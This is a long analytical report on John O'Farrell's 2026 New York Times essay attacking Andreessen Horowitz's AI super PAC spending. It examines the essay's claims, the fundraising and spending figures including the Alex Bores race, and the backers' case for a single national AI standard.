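# John O'Farrell's case against AI industry election spending

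## Who John O'Farrell is and how AI money entered the 2026 elections

John O'Farrell is an Irish-born engineer and former venture capitalist. On June 11, 2026, the New York Times ran his guest essay *We Can't Let My Former V.C. Colleagues Buy Off Our Democracy*, in which he accused friends and former business partners of using election money to prevent a serious debate about how to govern artificial intelligence. Those partners run Andreessen Horowitz (a16z), a Silicon Valley investment firm that Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz founded in 2009. By then, the firm and its founders had become the largest known donors to the November 2026 congressional midterms. Much of their money had gone to Leading the Future, a network of political committees that wants light, national rules for AI.

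### Fifteen years at Andreessen Horowitz

O'Farrell comes from Dublin, where he studied electronic engineering before moving to California in 1984 to study business at Stanford. He then worked for cable, internet and software companies, including Opsware, which Andreessen and Horowitz ran before they became investors. He worked mostly on business development and expansion abroad. In 2010 they hired him at their new firm as its first general partner besides themselves, a senior role in which he chose investments and shared in the profits. Wilkins's *Andreessen Horowitz Partner Quit Firm* calls him the first outside general partner. His best-known investment was Slack, the workplace messaging company. He joined its board in 2011 and was its lead director when Salesforce bought it in 2021.

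Accounts differ on whether he left the firm in 2013 or 2025. The earlier date traces back to *Andreessen Horowitz's First GP Moves Out of Investing Role* (2013), in which the technology journalist Kara Swisher reported that O'Farrell would make no new investments but would stay on to advise eight of the companies he had already backed, along with other start-ups in the firm's portfolio. He told her that at other firms a person was either an investor or gone, and that he was glad this one had room for something else. So he changed roles in 2013 but stayed at the firm. The charities he supports continued to list him there for years. Karam Foundation's *John O’Farrell* (2021) lists him as a partner, and UNICEF USA's *John O’Farrell*, its biography of him as a national board member, still listed him as a general partner in April 2024. By June 2026 UNICEF USA had changed the wording to "most recently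 served as".

In a first-person career profile, copied online as *John O'farrell*, O'Farrell wrote that he was a general partner from 2010 to 2025 and that he decided in May 2025 to leave. His last day may have come somewhat later that year.

O'Farrell has only hinted at why he left the firm. He wrote in the same profile that it had changed a great deal over 15 years, "but especially since July 2024". That month, the two founders announced their support for Donald Trump (Fortune, 2024) and explained in a long video which candidate they thought was better for start-ups. O'Farrell doesn't name Trump in the profile or the essay, so the idea that he left over politics is a plausible inference.

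O'Farrell decided to leave three months before Leading the Future was announced, so he seems to have come to oppose the AI campaign from outside, after a break that may have begun with the politics of 2024. He may have known that such a campaign was coming, but he has not said so in either text. Some coverage of the essay gave the impression that he resigned over AI. Wilkins's headline, for example, describes a partner quitting in horror at what his old colleagues "are doing to humankind".

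### What the law allows

American law capped what a person could give directly to a candidate in the 2026 elections at $3,500 for the primary and $3,500 for the general election. Gifts of this size buy goodwill at most. Follow the Crypto, a website that tracks the cryptocurrency industry's political giving, lists many gifts of exactly $7,000 from Andreessen and from Horowitz to members of Congress, each made in two payments.

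The large sums go through super PACs, political committees that may raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they neither give to candidates nor coordinate their spending with them. The Supreme Court opened the way for these committees in 2010 with *Citizens United v. FEC*, which let corporations spend freely on elections. Super PACs mostly make independent expenditures, which pay for advertisements, mailings and the like that support or oppose a candidate but are not planned with any campaign. A super PAC may, for example, run weeks of television ads telling people to vote for someone.

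Super PACs must report their donors to the Federal Election Commission, which oversees campaign finance. Dark money groups, often nonprofits, can spend on politics without disclosing their donors. Claypool (2026) points out in *The Rise of Corporate Supremacist Super PACs*, a study for the consumer group Public Citizen, that any total of an industry's spending based on public filings is therefore a minimum.

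The AI donors chiefly want Congress to pass a preemption law, a federal law that overrides state laws on the same subject. States have moved faster than Congress on AI. New York's RAISE Act, for example, puts safety duties on developers of the most advanced models, and a federal statute could override it. "A 50-state patchwork is a startup killer," Andreessen wrote in November 2025, in a post collected by the Revolving Door Project, a group critical of corporate influence in government. The next month Trump signed an executive order directing federal agencies to challenge "cumbersome" state AI rules. The order can start lawsuits and threaten funding, but it cannot override state law as an act of Congress can. Stan (2026), in *What AI companies want for their midterm millions*, describes the super PACs' aims as blocking state rules and punishing the lawmakers who push them.

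### The Fairshake model

Andreessen Horowitz had already helped pay for a similar campaign for cryptocurrency. Fairshake, the crypto industry's super PAC, used a method in the 2024 elections that other industries have since copied.

In May 2024 the firm's crypto arm announced a $25 million gift to Fairshake, one day after the crypto company Ripple had announced the same amount. Fortune (2024) put the total for Fairshake and its two affiliates at over $100 million. By Claypool's count, crypto companies put more than $170 million into that cycle's congressional races, over a third of all the corporate money in the cycle. Americans for Financial Reform, which campaigns for tighter financial regulation, puts the firm's share at $44 million, about a quarter of what Fairshake raised. Fortune put the firm's outlay at $47 million. A fund this large can matter before anyone spends it, because a legislator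 considering a crypto bill can imagine an opponent receiving $10 million.

Fairshake then spent some of the money against a few critics. Katie Porter, a Democratic congresswoman from California, was running in the March 2024 primary for a Senate seat. Sherrod Brown, a Democratic senator from Ohio, chaired the banking committee and was defending his seat in November. *The spectacular failure of the first AI Super PAC* (Piper, 2026) reports that Fairshake spent $10 million against Porter, $40 million against Brown and $2 million against Jamaal Bowman, a New York congressman. All three lost. After Brown's defeat, Fairshake announced that "thanks to our efforts, he will be leaving the Senate", a statement recorded by the journalist Molly White. Her *How crypto and AI lost the midterms* (White, 2026) adds that Brown won his way back to the Senate in 2026, despite even more crypto money spent against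 him.

It is hard to say how much the money affected those races, since either candidate might have lost anyway. Porter came third, behind Adam Schiff, a fellow Democrat with more money, and Steve Garvey, a Republican. Brown, a Democrat, was running in a state that Trump carried by about 11 points on the same day. The actual effect may not have mattered much for Fairshake's purposes, as long as other politicians believed that the money had decided the races.

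Most of the candidates Fairshake supported were in no danger. White calls this approach "back the winners", which means spreading fairly small amounts over many races that the favoured candidate would win anyway. This rewards friends and raises the success rate. Fairshake claimed to have won 91% of its races in 2024 and offered the figure as proof of what voters thought, but it is better evidence of how Fairshake picked its races. Backing favourites from both parties, as Fairshake did, also makes sense for a single-issue group. In his Astral Codex Ten essay *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds*, the blogger Scott Alexander observes that ordinary partisan groups have a great deal of money but little distorting effect, because a Democratic group wants Democrats to win and asks them for nothing their voters would dislike. A group that cares about one issue and will fund either party can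 ask candidates for what it wants on that issue.

The ads did not mention crypto. Those against Porter attacked her over campaign contributions, and those in Ohio promoted Brown's Republican opponent, the businessman Bernie Moreno. Few voters had strong feelings about crypto, and Piper thinks this is why the method worked at all. An ad has to move voters, so its makers choose whatever theme tests well, while politicians know who paid for it and can draw their own conclusion. O'Farrell's essay makes the same complaint about the AI industry's ads.

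### Leading the Future

AI money began going to Trump's circle soon after the 2024 election, starting with donations for his inauguration, according to *The AI Industry's Influence Operation* (2026) by the watchdog group Campaign Legal Center. A political network called Leading the Future then brought AI money into congressional races. Andreessen Horowitz and Greg Brockman, the president of OpenAI, launched the network in August 2025 as a $100 million venture. Fortune (2025) reported that it would support friendly candidates of both parties in state and national politics and oppose those it saw as holding the industry back. It would align with David Sacks, then the White House adviser on AI and crypto, on regulation.

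The network's two leaders came from opposite parties. Josh Vlasto had been chief of staff to Andrew Cuomo, the Democratic governor of New York, and a senior aide to Senator Chuck Schumer. He also helped run Fairshake, which helps explain why the two networks resemble each other. Zac Moffatt had been digital director of Mitt Romney's presidential campaign and is behind the Republican consultancy Targeted Victory. Transformer's *The GOP consultancy at the heart of the industry’s AI fight* quotes them describing their network to the Wall Street Journal as a "counterforce" to a "vast force" trying to slow AI down. Claypool cites another Journal report that Brockman and Chris Lehane, OpenAI's head of global affairs, both helped start the network. OpenAI has tried to distance itself from its executives' political activity.

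Leading the Future is a network of committees divided by party. Its lead committee, which has the same name, takes in nearly all the money and passes it on to Think Big, which spends on Democrats, and American Mission, which spends on Republicans. A third committee, Building the Future, appeared only in October 2026 to help candidates who favour data centres. The network also includes a nonprofit, Build American AI, which runs advertisements about policy. Axios' *AI industry-backed group to spend millions pushing regulation agenda* (2025) noted at the nonprofit's launch that it need not disclose its donors, so it counts as a dark money group. In May 2026 Campaign Legal Center filed a complaint against Think Big and American Mission, alleging in *AI Industry-Funded Super PACs Unlawfully Evaded Transparency Rules* (2026) that they had routed payments through shell companies to hide how they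 spent their money.

Four people gave $75 million of the $80.8 million that the network's super PACs had disclosed by November 2026. According to Citation Needed's *Leading the Future*, a page in White's database of political spending, Andreessen and Horowitz each gave $12.5 million on August 22, 2025, and the same amount again on February 11, 2026. Brockman and his wife Anna each gave $12.5 million on September 12, 2025. O'Farrell's essay names Joe Lonsdale, a co-founder of the data company Palantir, and the AI company Perplexity among the other donors. Ron Conway, a veteran investor and Democratic donor, gave $500,000 in October 2025, although a year earlier he had been furious with Fairshake over a $12 million purchase of advertising, as Moore (2025) recounts in *AI Industry Picks up Crypto’s Big Money Playbook*.

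The network announced much more money than it disclosed. When it launched, headlines cited $100 million, but the only large gifts on record were the founders' first $25 million. By the end of 2025 it had disclosed $50.8 million, according to Bloomberg Government's *Andreessen, Horowitz Fuel AI Industry's $51 Million Midterm Haul* (2026). Axios' *AI influence network takes shape as cash piles up* (2026) reported that by April 2026 Leading the Future was announcing more than $140 million for itself and its affiliates, about $60 million more than its super PACs had disclosed even by November. Money given to the nonprofit would explain part of the gap, but unpaid pledges probably explain more of it. Brockman told OpenAI's staff in the autumn that he had no plans to give a second $25 million, according to Stan's *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation to an AI super PAC* (2026).

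The network's spending closely followed the Fairshake pattern. Citation Needed counts $37.3 million in independent expenditures across 50 races, including $18.8 million supporting Republicans and $10.3 million supporting Democrats. The network spent the remaining $8.2 million against a single candidate, Alex Bores, the New York assemblyman who co-sponsored the RAISE Act and was running for Congress.

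Claypool notes that Meta, the owner of Facebook, was also putting $65 million into committees for state elections, and Anthropic, the maker of the AI model Claude, helped fund a rival network, Public First, which backs candidates who want stronger safeguards. Campaign Legal Center calculated that AI companies, executives and investors had given more than $180 million to the industry's super PACs and dark money groups by late September 2026.

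### The firm's total giving

In May 2026 the New York Times reported that Andreessen Horowitz and its two founders had given $115.5 million to federal politics since the 2024 election. Engadget's *Andreessen Horowitz is the midterm elections' biggest donor* repeated the figure. George Soros came next with $102.9 million and Elon Musk third with $85 million, in figures repeated by the Latin Times. Not all of the firm and founders' total was AI money. Common Dreams, a progressive news site, quoted the New York Times breakdown, and the last row below is calculated from it by subtraction.

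| Recipient | Amount | Share of total |
|---|---|---|
| Leading the Future (AI) | $50 million | 43% |
| Fairshake (cryptocurrency) | $47.5 million | 41% |
| MAGA Inc., Trump's super PAC | $12 million | 10% |
| Republican National Committee | nearly $0.9 million | 1% |
| Everything else | about $5 million | 4% |

The last row combines different kinds of donations. Follow the Crypto's list, which runs to April 2026, includes $1.75 million for a super PAC that works to elect Republican senators, smaller sums for both parties' campaign committees, and the $7,000 gifts to members of Congress from both parties. Nobody can say how much of the $12 million to MAGA Inc. was meant to advance crypto, to advance AI, or simply to support the president.

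Claypool, using corporate gifts reported for the 2026 cycle, concluded that the firm had "apparently shifted priorities" from crypto to AI. The Times's figures suggest that it added AI as a cause and kept supporting crypto. The Times also counted gifts from the last weeks of 2024, which may explain some of the difference. Either way, the firm and its founders gave much more than in the 2024 cycle, for which Americans for Financial Reform puts their giving at $63 million, a little over half the new total. They had given nearly all of the new money before O'Farrell wrote. When the Times repeated its count in late August, they still ranked first, with $115.3 million, according to the analysis reposted in RecentlyHeard's *Meet The Megadonors Who Have Poured $1.2 Billion Into The Midterms* (2026).

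## What the essay argues and whether its facts hold

O'Farrell's essay appeared on the New York Times website on June 11, 2026, twelve days before the Democratic primary in which Leading the Future was trying to defeat Alex Bores. It runs to about a thousand words and moves quickly from his arrival in California to the accusation against his former partners, and then to better uses for their money. Set out in order, O'Farrell's argument is this:

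1. AI is unlike earlier technologies. It could help cure cancer and also worsen biological risks, raise productivity while putting millions out of work, and concentrate economic power to an extreme degree.
2. Governing it well takes legislators who know enough about AI to turn public debate into lasting policy, and who are independent enough to do so.
3. Leading the Future raises money to intimidate such legislators, not to make the case for a policy.
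4. Political spending on this scale is toxic to democracy, whichever side does it.
5. Americans already think that the wealthy have rigged the system, and they worry about AI, so the spending will fail.
6. The industry could get balanced rules by engaging seriously and earning trust.

He concludes that the industry should put the money into education, research and public services instead.

The objection to big money does not depend on what the donors want. If huge sums distort elections, they do so whether Andreessen hopes to frighten legislators or to persuade them, and also when Anthropic pays. O'Farrell accepts this, writing that he understands why people set up Public First to counter Leading the Future but doesn't support its spending either.

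O'Farrell bases his charge of intimidation, which is a claim about motive, on two observations. Leading the Future chose Bores, a legislator who had co-sponsored an AI law, as its first target, and its ads against him hardly mentioned AI. O'Farrell infers that the real audience was every other legislator. That is a reasonable reading, but the fact that the ads rarely mentioned AI is weak evidence for it. A group that only wanted to replace Bores with someone friendlier would also run whichever ads moved voters most, as Fairshake did with crypto.

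His prediction of failure fits awkwardly with this charge, because a campaign that frightens enough legislators hardly needs to win elections. O'Farrell doesn't say whether failure would mean lost races, stricter laws or an angrier public, so anyone checking the prediction later has to choose the test.

O'Farrell also doesn't say which rules he wants. The essay doesn't discuss preemption, which is the donors' main aim, and it refers to the RAISE Act only as state-level regulation that Bores co-sponsored. Someone who wants a single national law and someone who wants the states to go first could both agree with nearly all of it. This probably helped the essay find readers, but it means O'Farrell disputes how his former partners pursue their policy without arguing that the policy is wrong.

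### What he concedes and what he discloses

O'Farrell accepts the donors' central worry that bad regulation could hobble a transformative technology, and he acknowledges that politicians have made some ill-informed attempts to regulate tech. He adds that none of his criticism is personal. The remaining dispute is whether election spending protects the industry from clumsy laws or makes them more likely. O'Farrell thinks trust would protect it better.

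O'Farrell discloses that people who want to expose the AI lobby more aggressively have approached him, and that he may contribute his own money. Coverage of the essay mentions no gift since then, though a gift to a nonprofit might never become public.

The disclosure complicates O'Farrell's position. He predicts that the backlash will grow fiercer "when voters learn" who is paying, and that candidates who accept the money may look bought. If he pays to tell voters about it during an election year, he is spending money to affect elections and to help make his own prediction come true. Still, a publicity campaign about AI money needn't support any candidate, and a modest one would hardly count as huge political spending.

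The Times's note under the essay says that O'Farrell still has investments in Andreessen Horowitz funds, with significant positions in AI and crypto. If light regulation makes AI companies more valuable, he is arguing against his own financial interest. But he could also believe that a public backlash is the bigger danger to those investments, in which case his argument serves his interest. Either way he has a stake in the issue, and he did not present himself as disinterested.

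### Facts, judgments and forecasts

O'Farrell labels many of his opinions with phrases such as "I believe" and "in my view", but not all of them.

| Claim | How he presents it | What kind of claim it is |
|---|---|---|
| Andreessen Horowitz helped found Leading the Future and gave heavily to Fairshake | As fact | Fact, and correct |
| Crypto companies neutered regulation by spending on the 2024 elections | As fact | Judgment about cause |
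| AI donors raised money to forestall a serious debate | As fact, later with "apparently" | Judgment about motive |
| Leading the Future wants to intimidate politicians | As his view | Judgment about motive |
| Huge political spending is toxic to democracy | As fact | Value judgment |
| The AI industry's spending will fail | As his belief | Forecast |
| The backlash will become fiercer as voters learn of the spending | As fact | Forecast |
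| Candidates who accept the money may look captured | As a risk | Forecast |

O'Farrell's accusation about motive weakens as the essay goes on. Near the top, he states flatly that powerful people in AI raised the money to forestall debate. Further down, he writes that they are "apparently" trying to stop it. He can support only the weaker version, since he left the firm before the network's launch and cites no conversation or document from inside it. His years at the firm mostly add credibility, and some sense of how his former partners think.

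O'Farrell's claim about crypto also needs more care, since Fairshake's targets might have lost anyway. He supports his description of the public mood in spring 2026 better, with links to a presentation by the polling firm Blue Rose Research and a Wall Street Journal article on the revolt against AI. In June, it was still a guess whether that mood would decide any votes.

O'Farrell writes that the committees help defeat "candidates" who want strict regulation, but Bores is the only target in Citation Needed's count. The network therefore threatened other candidates at most by making an example of him.

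### How much Leading the Future had raised

O'Farrell writes that Leading the Future "has raised over $125 million". Other reports that month gave lower figures. Axios' *AI money finds resistance on the campaign trail* (2026) put the total at over $100 million on June 24. WYSU's *AI and tech are trying to influence the midterm elections* (2026), an updated version of an NPR report first published on June 22, put it at more than $75 million. The figures differ so much because some cover what one committee received and others cover what a whole network announced.

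O'Farrell's $125 million figure dates from January 30, when super PACs filed their accounts for 2025. NOTUS (2026), a Washington news site, reported the network's statement that Leading the Future, its affiliated super PACs and its nonprofit groups had together raised that amount in the second half of 2025. The lead super PAC reported $50.3 million in its filing. O'Farrell cites an Axios article from the same day, so his figure was more than four months old when he used it, and he applied the network's total to "the PAC".

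| Amount | Date | What it counts |
|---|---|---|
| $50.3 million | End of 2025 | Receipts the lead super PAC reported |
| $125 million | January 2026 | The network's own total, nonprofit included |
| $75.5 million | End of March 2026 | Receipts the lead super PAC reported |
| $140 million | April 2026 | The network's own total, affiliates included |

The filed figures are easy to check. The Federal Election Commission (FEC, 2026) listed Leading the Future sixth among super PACs for 2025, with $50,310,579. Leading the Future's *Report of Receipts and Disbursements* (2026), which covers January to March, adds $25,225,222, all of it the firm's second $25 million apart from some bank interest. Together these come to $75.5 million, which matches the total in Transformer's *AI Campaign Finance Tracker* (2026) and NPR's number. This was the latest quarterly figure available when O'Farrell wrote.

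Some of the gap between the filings and the announcements is money in the nonprofit, Build American AI. NOTUS explains that the nonprofit reports only its total income to the tax authorities, once a year. It can still run ads that name a candidate and criticise his record on AI, as long as they avoid phrases like "vote against" or "defeat".

Unpaid pledges probably account for more, judging by the network's own January figures. It said it had raised $125 million and had $70 million in cash at the start of 2026. According to Bloomberg Government, the super PACs held $49.6 million of that cash, which leaves about $20 million elsewhere, presumably in the nonprofit. If the full $125 million had come in, the network would already have spent $55 million. Its super PACs had spent little more than $1 million, so the nonprofit would have had to spend over $50 million within a few months of its launch.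 It is much more likely that most of the $55 million had not arrived yet.

Two expected gifts would nearly fill the gap. The firm's second $25 million arrived in February. That month, Leading the Future told the New York Times that the Brockmans' second $25 million was due in the first quarter, according to *Greg Brockman backs out of a second $25m donation* (Stan, 2026). No public document confirms that the network counted both gifts in January.

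If it did, the total in O'Farrell's essay is $25 million too high. Brockman ruled out a further gift in a June message to OpenAI's staff and wrote that he felt terrible about how much the super PAC had distracted people at the company. The message wasn't public until the Times reported it on September 30, so O'Farrell had no public source for it when he wrote.

A different mistake is to count the same money twice when adding up the committees' totals. According to Transformer's *Think Big* (2026), the affiliate of that name had raised $25 million by mid-October, $24.5 million of it from Leading the Future. That $24.5 million is included in both groups' totals.

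The $100 million in Axios's June report may be the launch figure that Fortune and others reported in 2025. In January, City & State (2026), a New York politics magazine, still described that sum as a pledge to spend. In June, Axios reported it as money raised, although the network itself was by then claiming more.

O'Farrell's figure is therefore too high for the super PAC he names and too low for the network, which had announced $140 million two months earlier. The error barely weakens his case, since most readers who find $125 million alarming would also be alarmed by $75 million from four people. But if Leading the Future does want to intimidate politicians, a large announced total helps it do so, and a critic who repeats that total as money raised helps publicize the threat.

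### The looser totals

His vaguer sums are harder to defend. He opens with "hundreds of millions of dollars", a phrase Axios also used that month for all the industry-backed groups together. The network's announced $140 million and the $65 million Meta was putting into state elections add up to just over $200 million. But O'Farrell describes money raised by people "led by" his friends and former partners, and Meta ran its own campaign. Campaign Legal Center's later count of AI donors' giving, which included dark money groups, had passed $180 million only by late September.

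His statement that a handful of billionaires are together spending nine figures is closer to the truth. The four largest donors to Leading the Future had given $75 million by June, and the Brockmans' missing gift would have brought the total to exactly $100 million. Andreessen Horowitz and its founders had passed $100 million by themselves, but only if one counts their political spending on crypto and Trump, and O'Farrell was writing about attempts to stop debate on AI.

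O'Farrell's biggest error comes in his discussion of alternatives, where he refers to the hundreds of millions "spent on campaign consultants and negative ads". Most of that money had not been spent. Leading the Future still had $51 million in the bank at the end of March. As of the July update of NPR's report, all AI-focused super PACs together had spent $43.3 million on congressional races, according to OpenSecrets, a nonprofit that tracks campaign money. Most of the network's spending wasn't negative either, since 78% of its independent expenditures by November had gone to supporting candidates.

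O'Farrell's list of contributors also names Joe Lonsdale and Perplexity in the same sentence as Greg Brockman, though those two account for a small share of the money. Perplexity gave $100,000 and Lonsdale's company gave $250,000, together less than half of one percent of what the network's super PACs received.

### The sums for and against Alex Bores

The essay's most precise figures concern Bores, and they hold up well. O'Farrell puts the ads against Bores at $6 million. Think Big's *24/48 Hour Report of Independent Expenditures* (2026), filed on the day the essay appeared, gives a running total of $6.55 million for the race, up from $6.47 million in its report the previous evening. Super PACs must file these rapid reports when they spend close to an election, so the figures are much more up to date than those in the quarterly accounts.

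The running totals cover only the calendar year, so they leave out nearly $120,000 that Think Big spent on a first ad in December. O'Farrell's number was slightly low, and it was out of date almost immediately because the spending was rising so fast. On June 4, Transformer's tracker had shown $4.17 million spent against Bores, and the final total was $8.16 million. Higher figures also circulated. Bores (2026), in *Alex Bores*, an article The Nation published five days after the essay, had $10 million in its headline, more than Think Big ever reported spending on the race.

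O'Farrell writes that these ads "make little mention of A.I.", which is fair, though at least one did address AI policy. NPR quotes an early ad warning that laws like the RAISE Act would create a "chaotic patchwork" and crush innovation, the same argument the network's donors make in public. If it was the December ad, it accounted for about 2% of Think Big's spending on the race through June 11.

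Think Big then spent $326,000 on the January ad that O'Farrell describes. It attacked Bores over his past work at Palantir, which has immigration enforcement contracts. His campaign sent a letter that called the ad's statements false and demanded that the group stop running it. Think Big refused, City & State reported. O'Farrell mentions the denial but doesn't say whether he thinks it is true.

There is a stronger objection to O'Farrell's claim that the network wasn't arguing for its policy. The $125 million he cites includes the money of Build American AI, a nonprofit that runs policy campaigns. He can't count that money as part of the threat and then leave out the nonprofit's ads when he describes what the money is for. His claim holds for the super PACs' campaign against Bores, but less well for the network as a whole.

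For the money on Bores's side, O'Farrell gives more than $3 million from Public First Action, out of $6 million from four PACs. Transformer's June 4 figures were $5.5 million from three:

| Super PAC | Spent supporting Bores by June 4 |
|---|---|
| Jobs and Democracy PAC | $3.01 million |
| You Can Push Back | $1.90 million |
| Dream NYC | $0.58 million |

Another week of spending could easily have brought the total to $6 million, and a fourth group may have joined in that time.

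He is less exact about who was paying. Public First Action is a nonprofit, not a PAC, and the $3 million came from Jobs and Democracy PAC, a super PAC tied to it. He describes its backers as "executives from Anthropic and others", but Anthropic itself had given $20 million, and in April Axios called the company the nonprofit's only disclosed donor. Executives gave as well, including Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, who put $1 million into Public First's own super PAC in the second quarter, according to Axios' *Pro-AI super PAC keeps $31M ready for the midterms*. Over the same three months, the nonprofit gave nearly $10 million to Jobs and Democracy PAC.

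This slip matters more than the others because it makes Public First look more distant from Anthropic than it was. Brockman gave to Leading the Future as an individual, and OpenAI publicly disowned that group's views, whereas Anthropic gave to Public First from its own funds. O'Farrell holds that large sums are toxic whoever spends them, so by his own standard he had a stronger complaint against Public First than he made.

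The two sides looked about even when O'Farrell wrote, at roughly $6 million each, but did not stay even. An early version of NPR's report, Michigan Public's *An AI proxy war could reshape Congress* (2026), said that groups linked to OpenAI's investors and to Anthropic had together spent more than $15 million on the race. The updated report raised this to $23 million, or more than $29 million including other tech money, such as money from the crypto investor Chris Larsen, who launched You Can Push Back.

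Subtracting Think Big's $8.2 million leaves about $21 million on Bores's side. The New Republic's *The AI Industry Is Spending an Insane Amount* quotes a Leading the Future spokesperson giving the same figure. Bores's supporters outspent the network by about five to two, and he lost. Readers who know the race only from O'Farrell's essay would not guess that most of the outside AI and tech money went to the side favoring regulation.

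### The date, the headlines and the retellings

A reader posted the essay's full text to an online discussion group on the morning of June 11, and a copy on an Italian policy site has the same date. Some summaries date the essay to June 13, which might come from a print edition, but neither copy mentions one.

The Times headline above the article accuses O'Farrell's "former V.C. colleagues" of trying to buy off democracy, while the page's title accuses "Silicon Valley". Both are blunter than the text. O'Farrell does write of attempts to "buy political influence", but his main charge is that the donors frighten politicians, not that they pay them for favours.

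Retellings have changed the essay's subject as well as its tone. Wilkins wrote for the technology site Futurism that O'Farrell rebuked the industry for putting AI hype before the common good. But O'Farrell doesn't complain about hype. He thinks AI could transform medicine and schooling, and he wants the industry to fund an attempt to prove that it can cure cancer. *Former Andreessen Horowitz Partner John O'Farrell Quits, Criticizes Tech Industry's AI Hype*, a digest of Wilkins's article, states that O'Farrell quit "in May" but omits the year, so he seems to have resigned weeks before the essay instead of 13 months before.

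O'Farrell objects to how a few people are trying to shape the rules for AI. His main targets are investors and executives, beginning with his own former partners. The essay is not about AI ethics; he never uses the word "ethics" or accuses anyone of building dangerous systems. At times he writes more loosely of "the A.I. industry", but he also lists AI companies, alongside unions and civil rights groups, among those already having the conversation he wants politicians to join.

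## The case for the spending, as its backers make it

Andreessen Horowitz, its founders and Leading the Future seem not to have publicly answered O'Farrell's essay. A published summary of Capoot's news report *Former Andreessen Horowitz partner criticizes VC firm's anti-AI regulation efforts* quotes O'Farrell's charge of intimidation and mentions no response. But the firm has written a good deal about why it spends on politics and which AI laws it wants, and the network's leaders have given interviews. Much of this material is about the content of AI policy, which O'Farrell's essay hardly discusses.

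### Why the firm spends on elections

In December 2023 Horowitz announced that the firm would start giving to members of Congress. He called its partners "non-partisan, one-issue voters" who would back anyone optimistic about technology and oppose anyone who wanted to "choke off" important technologies, according to Axios' *Why Silicon Valley doesn't agree on AI's future* (2023).

Andreessen and Horowitz (2024) gave their fuller reasoning seven months later in *The Little Tech Agenda*. "Little Tech" is their name for start-ups, as opposed to established Big Tech companies. They argue that big companies seek regulatory capture, which means shaping the law so that newcomers cannot afford to comply with it. Big companies can do this because they have a strong presence in Washington, and start-ups do not. Andreessen and Horowitz conclude that bad government policy is now the greatest threat to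 start-ups, so somebody has to defend them in politics.

Whatever a politician's party or views on other subjects, they support those who support start-ups, oppose those who oppose start-ups, and work "in good faith" with those in the middle who have concerns. Leading the Future took the same position in its launch statement, reprinted in Georgia CEO's *AI Industry Launches "Leading the Future" to Drive U.S. AI Leadership* (2025), promising to oppose policies that stifle innovation or help China overtake the United States, "and those who support that agenda".

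The backers openly announced much of what O'Farrell accuses them of. They would say that organised interests normally behave this way. Unions and gun-rights groups have long told politicians which votes will bring their support and which will bring a challenger. O'Farrell's complaint is stronger when he objects to the amount of money, or to ads that avoid the issue the donors care about.

The backers also argue that the other side organised first. Moffatt and Vlasto used the word "counterforce" to make this point, and SiliconANGLE (2025) reported that they accused their opponents of trying to "erect a patchwork of regulation". When the network launched, Fortune named the prominent AI researchers Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the advocates of regulation whose message it would counter.

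The backers are right that their opponents funded advocacy first. Foundations worried about catastrophic risks from AI, notably Open Philanthropy, had paid for policy research and advocacy for years before 2025. But the super PAC Public First formed after Leading the Future, in order to oppose it. Leading the Future therefore responded to research and lobbying with election money, which is the step O'Farrell objects to.

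The spending is also lawful political speech. This may be the backers' safest argument, but they seldom make it. Andreessen and Horowitz present their giving as self-defence and don't mention free speech in *The Little Tech Agenda*. Their firm does, however, raise constitutional objections to some disclosure rules that governments might impose on AI companies.

Backers would argue that criticism of a candidate is the kind of speech the Constitution protects most strongly. Ads add to what voters hear, and the other side can reply, as Bores's supporters did at greater expense. Backers would also dispute O'Farrell's phrase "silencing debate", because a legislator who fears an ad campaign is still free to speak.

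This defence is a good argument against banning the ads, but O'Farrell is asking the donors to stop, and people can do damage while acting within their rights. The January ad about Bores's work at Palantir also gave voters no information about what the donors wanted from Congress, so the defence is weaker for that ad than for ads about AI policy.

### The argument for one national standard

The network's main policy argument is that companies cannot sensibly follow 50 different sets of AI rules. Matt Perault, who works on AI policy at Andreessen Horowitz, makes the most careful version of this argument in *Setting the Agenda for Global AI Leadership* (2025). He asks readers to imagine a messaging company that must offer one product in Florida and another in California. A large company can assign some of its hundreds of lawyers and some of its engineers to the changes. A start-up may not have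 a single full-time lawyer, and any engineer who works on compliance stops developing the product. Complying with the same laws therefore takes a much larger share of a small firm's resources.

Perault gave an example in *Catching Up on the Current Moment in AI Policy*, a 2026 a16z podcast with his colleague Collin McCune. He said a company in the firm's portfolio had not noticed a state bill that would essentially have put it out of business. He did not name the company or the bill, so outsiders cannot check the story.

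The two also said that state legislators introduced more than 1,000 AI bills in 2025, passed around 200 of them, and had introduced roughly 1,500 more in 2026 by the time of the podcast. Some of the bills were extreme. An early draft of one in Tennessee would have put using AI for work that requires a licence, such as medicine or law, in the same class of crime as first-degree murder, though Perault said the bill had since become much better. Most bills fail, so the number introduced exaggerates the burden, but 200 new laws in a year are still a lot for a company without a lawyer to read.

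The argument is much weaker when applied to the RAISE Act, the law that the network fought hardest. The act covers only large developers, so an ordinary start-up has little to fear from it. New York also brought the final version closer to California's law. A commentary in Fortune (2026) claims that the worry about a patchwork "bears little resemblance to reality", because the states that have acted are in effect setting national standards. That claim gives too little weight to the many narrower bills, such as those on chatbots, but it describes the rules for the most advanced models fairly well.

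Another, simpler way to protect small firms is to exempt them. Andreessen Horowitz itself wants to exempt less powerful models from the disclosure rule it proposes. An exemption wouldn't help a start-up that hopes to build one of the most advanced models, but few start-ups can afford to try.

Critics doubt that Andreessen Horowitz is really concerned about small companies. An article in Tech Policy Press, a site that covers technology and democracy, dismisses the Little Tech agenda as self-serving. Masnick (2026) notes on the technology site Techdirt that Andreessen has been on Meta's board for years. The firm does have a financial interest in start-ups, but its argument may still be correct.

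The firm's definition of a small company is harder to defend. In its advice to the White House on AI policy, a16z wrote that all recent cutting-edge AI products had come from start-ups, not Big Tech incumbents. That can be close to true only if OpenAI and Anthropic count as start-ups. Under that definition, "Little Tech" includes some of the companies best able to pay for lawyers, and the president of one of them was among Leading the Future's largest donors.

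#### Interstate commerce

The Constitution gives Congress the power to regulate commerce between states, and the spending's backers argue that this covers AI models because they cross state lines. Perault points out that Texas and California did not set the country's policy for the space race, and that Congress took charge of telecommunications in the 1930s. He argues that Congress should govern how companies build models, and states should punish harmful uses within their borders.

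Congress can override state AI laws if it chooses, so the argument is mostly about whether it should. Many state politicians, including Republicans, think it shouldn't. The Daily Upside, a business news site, reported that nearly 300 state lawmakers had signed a letter by a South Carolina Republican opposing efforts to curtail state AI laws. Florida's Republican governor, Ron DeSantis, said of his plans for AI rules, "We have a right to do this."

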